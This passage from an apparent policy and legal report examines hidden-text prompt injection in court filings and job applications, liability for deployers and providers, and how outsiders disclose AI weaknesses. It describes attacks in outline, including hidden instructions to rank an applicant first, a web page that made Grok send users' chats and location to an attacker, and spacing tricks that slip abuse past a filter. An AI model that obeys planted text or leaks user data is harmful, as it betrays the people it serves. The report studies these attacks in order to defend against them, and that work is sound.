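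On 6 August he withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott now has to bring paper copies to the clerk's office. The lawsuit continues. This sanction is milder than the Brazilian fine and better suited to the offence, because white type leaves no mark on paper. Elliott objects that the clerk scans paper filings and that pale grey text could survive the scan. That is possible, but a careful reader could also find any text dark enough to scan.

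The same remedy would not work everywhere. Bush and Gray point out that the US patent office charges $400 for filing an application on paper and that its examiners use AI to search applications. The deterrent there would have to be losing the patent. A court can declare a patent unenforceable if the applicant meant to deceive the examiner and the patent would not have been granted without the deception.

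### Does a job applicant who hides text deserve the same?

Like Elliott, a job applicant who hides text in a file sends the software a message that the human reader never sees. The applicant's rivals are worse off than Elliott's opponent, who could at least inspect the filing. But people who file documents in court owe the court a duty of candour, and lawyers accept further duties when they join the profession. An applicant has to be truthful about facts but has made no comparable promise about the contents of a file.

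The seriousness of the offence depends mainly on what the applicant hid. An invented degree is a lie whether or not the text is visible, and an employer can fairly reject the applicant for it or dismiss them later. A hidden list of skills the applicant really has deceives nobody about their abilities, though it may give them an unfair advantage over people who left the same skills out. A hidden instruction to rank the candidate first is closer to Elliott's text, because the applicant is trying to replace the employer's judgement with their own.

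Employers also have much weaker evidence than the two courts did, because a friend, a paid CV writer or a file converter may have added the hidden text. Both courts punished the attempt alone, and Spader did so only after a hearing. An employer that rejected applicants just because a detector flagged them would be punishing them without a hearing. It would be fairer to score the visible text, ask applicants for an explanation before taking further action, and reject outright only those who lied about their qualifications.

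Rejecting a job applicant who manipulated the system doesn't compensate the rival who missed an interview. Bush and Gray suggest that applicants and other people outside the legal profession could face claims for fraud or unfair competition. But a fraud claim normally belongs to the person who relied on the deception, here the employer. The rival would also have to identify the manipulator, and few job applicants have enough money to be worth suing.

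### What a deployer should have foreseen

In common-law countries, a person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. What counts as reasonable depends partly on which dangers the defendant could foresee. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. A defendant is careless if

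*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a law firm could check incoming documents for hidden text at a cost of $2,000 a year. Without the check, there is a 5% chance each year that hidden text will distort an AI summary and cost a client $100,000. The expected loss is $5,000, so the firm should pay for the check.

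Publicity changes *P*, or at least the value that a defendant can claim to have assumed. Before anyone had described hidden text in documents, a firm could honestly have put the probability near zero. That estimate is no longer plausible after years of research and press coverage, and two widely reported court cases. Law firms now warn clients about hidden text. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, for example, advises employers to look for it in résumés.

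A deployer can still argue that it was the victim of an attack, but this defence has become weaker. A third party's deliberate wrongdoing can sometimes relieve a careless defendant of liability, but usually not when the defendant had a duty to guard against that wrongdoing. A warehouse that left its doors unlocked, for example, can't simply blame the burglar. The defence is much stronger for a deployer that checked for hidden text but missed an attack that used a new technique, since no available safeguard stops every attack.

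*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a tribunal may treat a company that relies on a chatbot, although the case involved no attack. The chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Another page of the website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

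The decision doesn't bind other courts, but by its reasoning an airline would have trouble blaming an outsider who planted false refund terms in a page the chatbot reads, because the customer sees only the airline's answer. The airline would have a stronger case if it had taken sensible precautions. It would almost certainly win against a customer who had manipulated the chatbot into promising a refund, since that customer would know the promise was false.

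Lawyers face similar risks when they use AI to read the other side's documents. Bush and Gray think a lawyer who neither screens those documents nor checks the AI's summary may breach professional duties of competence and supervision, but they add that courts and regulators are still working out the standard of care. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) points to recent cases in which American courts criticised lawyers for failing to notice an opponent's invented citations. Hidden text is harder to notice than a false citation, but a lawyer can often expose it in seconds by copying the whole document into a plain text editor.

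Courts that use AI are also deployers, and a 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice requires judges to review AI output critically and makes them fully responsible for their decisions. Ramos Neto and his co-authors conclude that if hidden text influences a ruling unnoticed, that alone proves the court failed to supervise the system. This is convincing when a judge signs a draft without reading the petition, but it goes too far when an AI summary leaves out one document among several hundred, because even a diligent judge might miss the omission.

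A rejected job applicant has much less recourse under negligence law. In common-law countries, an employer generally owes applicants no duty to rank them correctly, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract or similar relationship. An honest applicant could therefore prove that the employer ignored a well-known weakness and still lose the case.

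### When the provider or the developer answers for the decision

The provider usually knows more than the deployer about how its system extracts text, and is better placed to fix it. Galileu, a system used in Brazilian courts, checks for hidden instructions and blocks those it finds. By contrast, Sagin reports that the public documentation of LexIA, a tool the courts of Mato Grosso built for themselves, describes human review and activity logs but no filter that separates visible from invisible text. One successful block doesn't show how many attacks Galileu misses, but it makes it harder for another provider to claim that nobody could have expected such a check.

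The leading American case on a provider's liability for hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns discrimination, not manipulation. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied unsuccessfully for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the work of rejecting candidates. In 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim.

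On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of the latest claims go ahead. According to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, she accepted that California's discrimination law could cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software rejects disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was the employers' agent. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, describes the ruling as mainly procedural.

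Workday says its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). If a court agrees, responsibility stays mostly with the employers. If the agency argument succeeds, providers will face more liability as their software takes over more of the decision, which is also what makes the software worth buying. Even then, discrimination law would help an applicant who lost out because of hidden text only if the harm fell mainly on a protected group.

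The developer of the underlying model is the furthest from the harm. It knows that its model sometimes follows planted instructions, and it can measure how often and train the model to resist. But it usually doesn't know that a particular hiring tool passes hidden white text to the model, and it can't see the page as a human reader would. The developer can be even further removed when a provider switches between models, as LexIA can between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A claim would be much stronger if the developer had exaggerated the model's resistance to attack or concealed a weakness that the provider could have worked around.

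### Liability without carelessness in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They have to show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

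A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so a model's developer could be liable as well as the provider. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but few could make that argument about hidden text by the end of 2026.

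Under Article 13, a producer can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party, such as an attacker, if a defect in the product also caused the damage. Suppose a hospital uses software to summarise patients' records, and someone hides text in a referral letter that makes the software leave out an allergy. If the patient is harmed and the court finds the software defective, the producer has to pay in full, though it may then try to recover money from the attacker. The patient still has to prove the defect, and a successful attack isn't enough to prove it, because people aren't entitled to expect software that nobody can mislead.

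The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. An applicant who loses a €40,000 job because someone else's hidden text manipulated the screening tool cannot recover the lost wages under the directive, however defective the tool was. The same limit applies to a person wrongly refused a loan. If the hospital patient misses three months' work, the directive does cover those wages, because the loss results from an injury.

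The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It was meant to make it easier to sue over harm from AI under national negligence laws, including for kinds of loss that the Product Liability Directive excludes. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The directive would have helped the job applicant only partly, since claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused their loss and that national law compensates such a loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

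### Contracts that move the risk

A contract often settles who bears the cost before anyone goes to court. Suppose an employer pays €20,000 a year for a screening tool under a contract that limits the provider's liability to one year's fees. If manipulation leads to €300,000 in claims and legal costs, the employer bears at least €280,000, even if the provider's software was entirely to blame. The provider may have accepted a similar limit in its own contract with the model's developer, so the risk can fall on the organisation that understands the system least.

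Providers can reasonably argue for limits on their contractual liability, because they don't control which decisions an employer hands over to the software or whether anyone checks the results, and unlimited liability would raise the price for every customer. This argument is persuasive if the employer has switched off a hidden-text check or ignored the instructions, but not if the fault lies in extraction software that the employer can't inspect or change. In that case the provider can prevent the harm far more cheaply than the employer can, and a contract that frees the provider from the cost of the harm also removes its incentive to prevent it.

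Contracts divide the cost only between the companies that sign them. An employer can't escape a discrimination claim by pointing to its supplier's terms, and a producer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. Like Bush and Gray, Mintz advises customers to ask vendors how their tools deal with hidden text. If the contract repeats the vendor's answer, the customer can enforce it. A promise to compare the extracted text with the visible page is easier to test in court than a promise of "reasonable security".

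### Proving that manipulation changed the result

The judges in Brazil and Connecticut punished the attempt, so they didn't have to find that the hidden text had worked. But someone who wants compensation has to prove that the model received the text, that the text changed the model's output, that the output changed the decision, and that the decision caused the loss.

A quick test can mislead. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against it and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. That was one run of one model, and a model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable evidence. Running the document with and without the hidden text, many times each, on the system the defendant actually used would be more informative.

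Suppose an honest applicant missed the top ten, and an expert reruns the ranking. With a rival's hidden text in place, the applicant reaches the top ten in 20% of runs. Without it, they do so in 70%. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the first figure and *p*<sub>0</sub> the second. If the hidden text never helps the applicant, the probability that it cost them the interview is

(*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) = (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 62.5%.

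The probability that the applicant lost the interview because of the hidden text is above the 50% that civil courts in common-law countries normally require. But if ten equally good candidates are competing for one job, the probability that the applicant lost the job because of it is about 6%, so under the ordinary rule the applicant would recover nothing for the lost salary.

Some courts will compensate a lost chance instead. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld an award of £100 to an actress who had missed the final selection in a contest because the organiser failed to notify her properly. By that reasoning, a 6.25% chance of a €40,000 salary would be worth €2,500 for the first year. But the actress had a contract with the organiser, and job applicants rarely have one with the employer.

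Causation is even harder to prove when several people manipulate the system. Suppose an employer interviews the top ten applicants, and an applicant who deserved tenth place came twelfth because two weaker candidates hid text in their applications. If just one of the two had been honest, the applicant would have come eleventh and still missed an interview. Each manipulator can therefore argue that their own text made no difference. The employer can't, because a filter that removed both texts would have put the applicant back in tenth place. This makes causation easier to prove against the employer, although the employer often avoids liability because it owed the applicant no duty of care.

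The people the applicant wants to sue also hold most of the evidence, including the rivals' files, the extracted text and the model's settings. The Product Liability Directive lets courts order a producer to disclose evidence and, in difficult technical cases, presume a defect or a causal link, but only for the kinds of damage it covers. Ramos Neto et al. note that Brazil has no procedure for preserving the original file or the version of the system so that experts can run it again. If the provider has since replaced the model, a rerun can show only how a different system would have ranked the candidates.

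## How should weaknesses found by outsiders be reported and published?

People harmed by a manipulated system usually learn about its weakness too late or never. A researcher who finds the weakness before anyone exploits it must decide whom to tell and when to publish. For ordinary software, researchers and companies have spent about 30 years developing a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher reports the weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time.

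### The routine for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher finds that the search box of an online shop lets anyone read the customer database. The researcher privately reports the fault to the company that makes the shop's software, and includes the exact steps to reproduce it. The company follows the steps to confirm the fault, then writes a fix. Once shops have had time to install the fix, the company or the researcher publishes a description of the fault. An authorised organisation also gives it an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue managed by the American non-profit MITRE. Shops can then look up whether their version has the fault.

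If the company rejects or ignores the report, the researcher can publish anyway, which gives the company a reason to act. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) mentions a Google team that found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT. The team told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days and then published. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of fixes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process, and US civilian agencies must have one too.

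### Why language models don't fit the routine

A fix for a fault in ordinary software removes it, but a language model's weakness often has no complete fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading systems in 2025 and found that people could still bypass the safeguards of every one, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say companies can usually fix a jailbreak, a way round a model's safety rules, once they know about it. Both statements can be true, because a developer can block one attack without removing the tendency that made it possible. A researcher who waits for a complete fix before publishing may therefore never publish.

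One weakness can also affect many companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls the broadest jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". If one developer announces its fix early, attackers can try the same method on other companies' models.

An attack's results vary between runs. If an attack works in 40% of attempts, a company that tries it three times has a 22% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.6<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.22) and may close the report as mistaken. Confirming a fix takes even more attempts. If the attack still works 5% of the time, the company needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A useful report therefore states how many attempts the researcher made and how many succeeded. Even then, the company may update the model overnight, and an outsider usually can't tell which version answered.

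People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. MITRE's definition requires a weakness that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, and in 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. They give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is therefore of little use, and a report of thousands may only mean that the filter needs more training data. But a simple procedure that gets any message past the filter is worth reporting.

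Companies' reporting programmes cover different weaknesses. When Cattell and colleagues wrote, Microsoft's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting faults, excluded prompt injection unless it reached other users' private information. OpenAI and Anthropic have since launched programmes for safeguard bypasses, which AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre consider potentially useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But many smaller companies have no channel for reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

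### Judging a model against its own description

Cattell and colleagues propose a process called coordinated flaw disclosure. Each company publishes a model card, a document that states what its system is for, how well it should work and which known weaknesses the company can't or won't fix within a year. Any unexpected behaviour outside that description counts as a flaw, so the process doesn't rely on a universal definition of a vulnerability.

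A researcher submits sample inputs together with the outputs the system shouldn't have produced. The company checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour contradicts the model card. It can reject the report if either check fails or if the researcher picked unrepresentative samples. The researcher can then appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the company's confidential data. If the company or the panel accepts the report, software reruns the samples from time to time, because a later version of the model may bring the flaw back.

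Suppose a platform promises in its model card that its filter catches 90% of abusive posts. A researcher who submits 50 missed posts has proved very little, since a filter that does so still misses 1,000 of every 10,000 abusive posts. But if the researcher takes 50 posts that the filter blocks, changes their spacing and gets 48 through, that is strong evidence of a flaw. Some changes to test phrases had about that effect on Twitch's AutoMod. The company could still reject the report if it had listed altered spacing as a known weakness in the model card.

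The main problem with the proposal is that the company writes the model card by which everyone will judge it. Cattell and colleagues would expand the card to cover any use of a model that becomes common, whether or not the company planned for it. A developer then couldn't ignore résumé screening once many employers used its model that way, but it could still list hidden text as a weakness it doesn't intend to fix. Publishing that exclusion is still useful, because an employer who reads that a screening tool doesn't handle hidden text knows to check for it or buy another product.

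Organisers tried the process at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, using model cards, a platform for reports and an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues, who include one of the three people behind the proposal, say the trial showed that outsiders can do structured testing at scale. However, the participants had an invitation to test and a company ready to respond, which most people who find a weakness do not have.

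### One report for several recipients

In a 2025 paper, *In-house evaluation is not enough*, Longpre and colleagues argued for better reporting by third parties. Developers can't anticipate every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model, and outsiders bring independence and knowledge of those settings. In 2026, Longpre and several of the same colleagues presented FLARE-AI, a tool for such reports, at the ICML conference. It accepts reports of any flaw, defined as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a system's safety or security policy, even if the policy is unwritten or nobody has exploited the flaw yet.

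Before building the tool, they compared 12 existing reporting systems, one of which, from the OECD, is a framework without a public form. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, nine offered a way to make reports public, and eight shared reports with other affected organisations. The number of fields ranged from 7 to 53, as this selection shows:

| Reporting form | Covers | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
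|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's systems | 7 | 4 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's systems | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
| Google | Google's systems | 10–12 | 8–9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any system | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 53 | 15 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 17–30 | 6 | Yes |

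A short form is quick to fill in but may leave out what the company needs to reproduce the flaw, such as whether the researcher used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Only the forms from Google and CERT, a coordinator of software vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, included a question about whether the flaw was already public. Companies need to know this to decide what to fix first.

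Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Researchers who report flaws wanted a simple form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by requiring only six fields and showing others when they are relevant. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
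- Could someone use it with bad intent?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which fields appear next. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI refers the person to the proper authorities and blocks the report, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime.

The finished report is a structured file that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download it and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, public agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected models and the type of flaw, then sends the file through their software interfaces or official email addresses. Developers get the full technical details, while incident databases get only public information. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy of the reports or prepare the reports that companies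 must file with regulators.

Suppose a researcher finds that a résumé-screening product misreads hidden text whichever of three developers' models it uses. The researcher may now have to fill in a different form for each developer, and another for the company that sells the product. FLARE-AI could replace the three developers' forms with one. It would help less with the seller, which may not be on the list and may have no reporting channel. Yet the seller could be the only company able to remove the hidden text before the model reads it.

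Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three recipients and 18% with 20. It therefore makes sense to send the full report only to organisations that can fix the flaw or coordinate the response.

Longpre and colleagues compared the existing systems by criteria they chose themselves and then proposed their own tool, FLARE-AI, so its good results in the comparison aren't independent evidence. The team also includes staff from Google, CERT and the organisations behind two of the databases in the survey. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI also has no way of its own to make a report public, so it doesn't help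 much when a company fails to respond.

### What happened to two reports in 2026

Mindgard, a British AI security company, found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence. It reported the problem to OpenAI in May and got an automated reply, according to a BBC investigation summarised by the Nigerian news site Nairametrics. OpenAI's first fix was easy to get round. Mindgard said OpenAI took further action only after the BBC called, and that small changes could still defeat the new safeguards. OpenAI said it had investigated and added protections against this type of request.

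In the second case, Adversa AI, another security company, found that a specially prepared web page could make xAI's chatbot, Grok, send an attacker the user's name, approximate location and current conversation. Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) reports that Adversa told xAI on 3 June through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. xAI confirmed the report but did not say when it would fix the weakness, and did not answer reminders on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, according to РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты*, and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, declined to comment. At the end of August the weakness still had no fix and no CVE identifier.

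Adversa's attack succeeded in about 40% of 20 attempts. Most failures occurred because Grok made mistakes processing the page, not because a safeguard blocked the attack. A more capable model might make fewer such mistakes, so the attack could become more reliable without any further effort by the attacker.

Adversa went public about eleven weeks after its first report, a little short of the customary 90 days. Users could then avoid asking Grok to read unfamiliar pages, but attackers could also learn of a method that still worked. It is hard to blame Adversa for not agreeing on a date with a company that had stopped replying. Adversa never reported a related weakness in Google's Gemini, because Google's bounty programme doesn't cover jailbreaks. By August the attack worked much less often on Gemini, and Adversa doesn't know why. This case suggests that some researchers won't report a weakness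 if they don't expect a reward.

Companies can act much faster. When the US government's AI testing institute, CAISI, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Those vulnerabilities involved conventional software faults, which are easier to fix than a model's behaviour, and a government institute may get a company's attention more easily than a small security firm. The Mindgard and Grok cases also became news partly because the responses were poor, so they show that private reports can fail but not how often.

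### Permission to test

Researchers often can't look for weaknesses without breaking a service's terms. For example, Twitch kept banning the bots that tested AutoMod, and Google prohibits automated queries without its permission. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban can end a study before the researcher has enough data to make a convincing case.

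Researchers may also face legal action. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a company may argue that anyone who breaks its terms has no authorisation. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research. That policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing. US copyright law also restricts breaking the technical locks that protect software, with limited exemptions for security research.

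A safe harbour is a promise or rule that nobody will sue, prosecute or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. IBM (2025) offers one to people who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability" and take care to avoid harm. That wording clearly covers testing whether an outsider can steal data. It less clearly covers testing whether a moderation filter blocks harmless posts about disability, because a filter that does so may still be secure. OpenAI says it values hackers who act in good faith and refers them to the detailed rules of its bounty programme, which researchers need to read before they start.

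In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security. It would remove much of the uncertainty about testing filters and screening tools, but only at companies that adopt it.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. A researcher who wants to test a screening product with invented résumés may need permission from the model's developer, the product's provider and the employer that uses it. The employer has good reason to refuse if the invented résumés would compete with real applicants. The provider could offer a test copy to let the researcher test the product without harming anyone. No company can waive the criminal law, so a developer's promise doesn't protect a researcher whose tests produce child sexual abuse material.

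Companies reasonably worry that abusers will pose as researchers. They could ask researchers to register their test accounts, limit their attempts and avoid other people's data. These conditions make it easier to tell a study from an attack, but mandatory registration would let a company refuse researchers it expects to criticise it. An outside body could handle registration to reduce that risk.

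### When to publish a weakness in a moderation filter

When a researcher publishes a way past a moderation filter, the targets of abuse learn that the filter doesn't protect them well, and abusers learn how to evade it. With ordinary software, users can protect themselves by installing a fix. Only the platform can change a moderation filter, but users who know about a weakness can take other precautions. For example, a streamer who knows that a filter misses disguised slurs can recruit more human moderators.

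Immediate publication puts the most pressure on the company. In July 2026 a researcher revealed that an xAI programming tool was uploading users' entire code repositories. xAI stopped the uploads within hours but gave no official notice, according to *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026). Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports that researchers who had found a data leak in a Grok tool got no response from its maker until they tagged Elon Musk on X. Both were ordinary software faults, however. xAI could stop the uploads by changing a setting on its servers, but a filter that fails to understand coded insults can't be fixed that way.

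A simple model helps to compare the options. Suppose that a private report leads to a fix after *T*<sub>0</sub> weeks and immediate publication leads to one after *T*<sub>1</sub> weeks, but that publication also multiplies evasion by *k* until then. Immediate publication lets fewer abusive posts through only if

*kT*<sub>1</sub> < *T*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose 1,600 posts a week evade a platform's filter, and a private report would lead to a fix in 12 weeks, after 19,200 posts had got through. If immediate publication triples evasion but the platform fixes the filter in three weeks, 14,400 posts get through. If the fix takes six weeks, 28,800 do. Immediate publication is therefore risky, because it helps only if the platform responds quickly, and a weakness in a language model may take a long time to fix.

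The disclosure model also depends on a fix eventually working. If none does, a researcher who agrees to wait for one may keep the weakness secret indefinitely, while evaders discover it by trial and error and the people who rely on the filter remain unaware of it. A delay should end on a fixed date, whether or not the platform has a fix.

Partial publication can reduce the risk when that date arrives. The researcher could publish the success rate, the number of attempts, the languages and kinds of abuse affected, and the company's response, but withhold the altered texts and the program that produced them. FLARE-AI follows the same principle by providing full details to developers and public information to databases. Partial publication works best for attacks that take skill to reproduce. A general description can be enough to reproduce a crude trick, because anyone who reads that a filter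 fails when people change the spacing can try it within a minute. In that case the researcher should publish only the failure rate until the platform has had time to respond.

Withholding details also makes the claim harder to check. The platform can dismiss the figures as unrepresentative, and other researchers can't repeat the test. An independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose could examine the full evidence and confirm the result without publishing the method.

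Researchers have much less reason to delay publication when the weakness is that a filter blocks harmless speech. For example, an audit found that AutoMod blocked most of the educational and supportive sentences it was tested on. Publishing that finding doesn't help anyone post abuse, and streamers learn from it that the filter may block harmless messages from their viewers. Researchers can publish such a result immediately, even if they keep an evasion method from the same study private.

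For evasion methods, a sensible default is for the researcher to report the method privately and publish part of it after about 90 days. The researcher should publish sooner if many abusers already use the method, since secrecy then protects few people, and could allow a few more weeks if the platform can show that a fix is nearly ready. When several companies' filters share the weakness, the same publication date should apply to all of them, because publishing the weakness in one filter exposes the others. A coordinator such as CERT is better placed to set that date than any of the companies, which may want to announce their own fix first.

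## What must companies tell authorities, customers and the people affected?

Researchers can usually choose whether to report a weakness, but EU law requires companies to report certain attacks and accidents to the authorities. It will soon also require providers of high-risk systems to tell their customers about known limits. People harmed when someone manipulates a system have the weakest rights, because no general rule entitles them to be told.

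### Authorities: attacks on software products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of these products have had to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, which is a weakness that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. The other is a severe incident, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into the manufacturer's security updates. The deadlines are as follows:

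| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

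Manufacturers report through an online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the first version works only in English and through a web form. It doesn't yet accept voluntary reports from researchers.

Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, which isn't binding, a manufacturer counts as aware of an event once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that the event occurred. A customer complaint or media report can start the reporting period, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer learned of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026),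 so companies have to keep their own proof that they reported on time. Jones Day (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and says manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September.

The deadline for the final report suits language models poorly, because the 14 days start only when a fix or other protective measure, such as a filter for hidden text, is available. A vendor that finds no way to reduce the weakness therefore never has to send a final report, though the response team can ask it for interim reports.

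Many AI tools fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they run only online. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) explains that the Act covers software people install, but not necessarily software they only access remotely. A screening tool that recruiters open in a browser is therefore probably exempt. If the vendor also offers a mobile app that shows rankings calculated on its servers, the app is a product, and the server software it depends on counts as part of it. Two vendors with the same weakness could therefore have different duties because only one offers an app, which makes no difference to job applicants.

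Online services from medium-sized and larger companies may instead fall under the EU's NIS2 directive on network security. Its deadlines are similar but apply only to significant incidents, such as those that severely disrupt a service or cause considerable damage to other people.

### Authorities: serious incidents with AI

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

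- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

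It is less clear when this duty starts. The AI Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. No hiring tool is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, so on the better reading, providers of these tools do not have to report anything yet.

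The grace period for older systems creates a longer gap because it covers almost the whole of the EU's AI Act, not just the design requirements. A tool that reaches the market before December 2027 can therefore stay exempt from incident reporting for as long as the grace period applies to it.

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus has since changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the Commission's AI Office, while one that builds on another company's model will usually report to a national authority.

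Article 55 covers the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must test these models against attacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

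### One hiring tool, several laws

Suppose an employer discovers in 2029 that its screening tool favours résumés with hidden lists of skills. Several recently shortlisted applicants had hidden text in their résumés, and nobody knows which honest applicants missed out on interviews as a result. The tool came onto the market in 2028, so the grace period doesn't apply.

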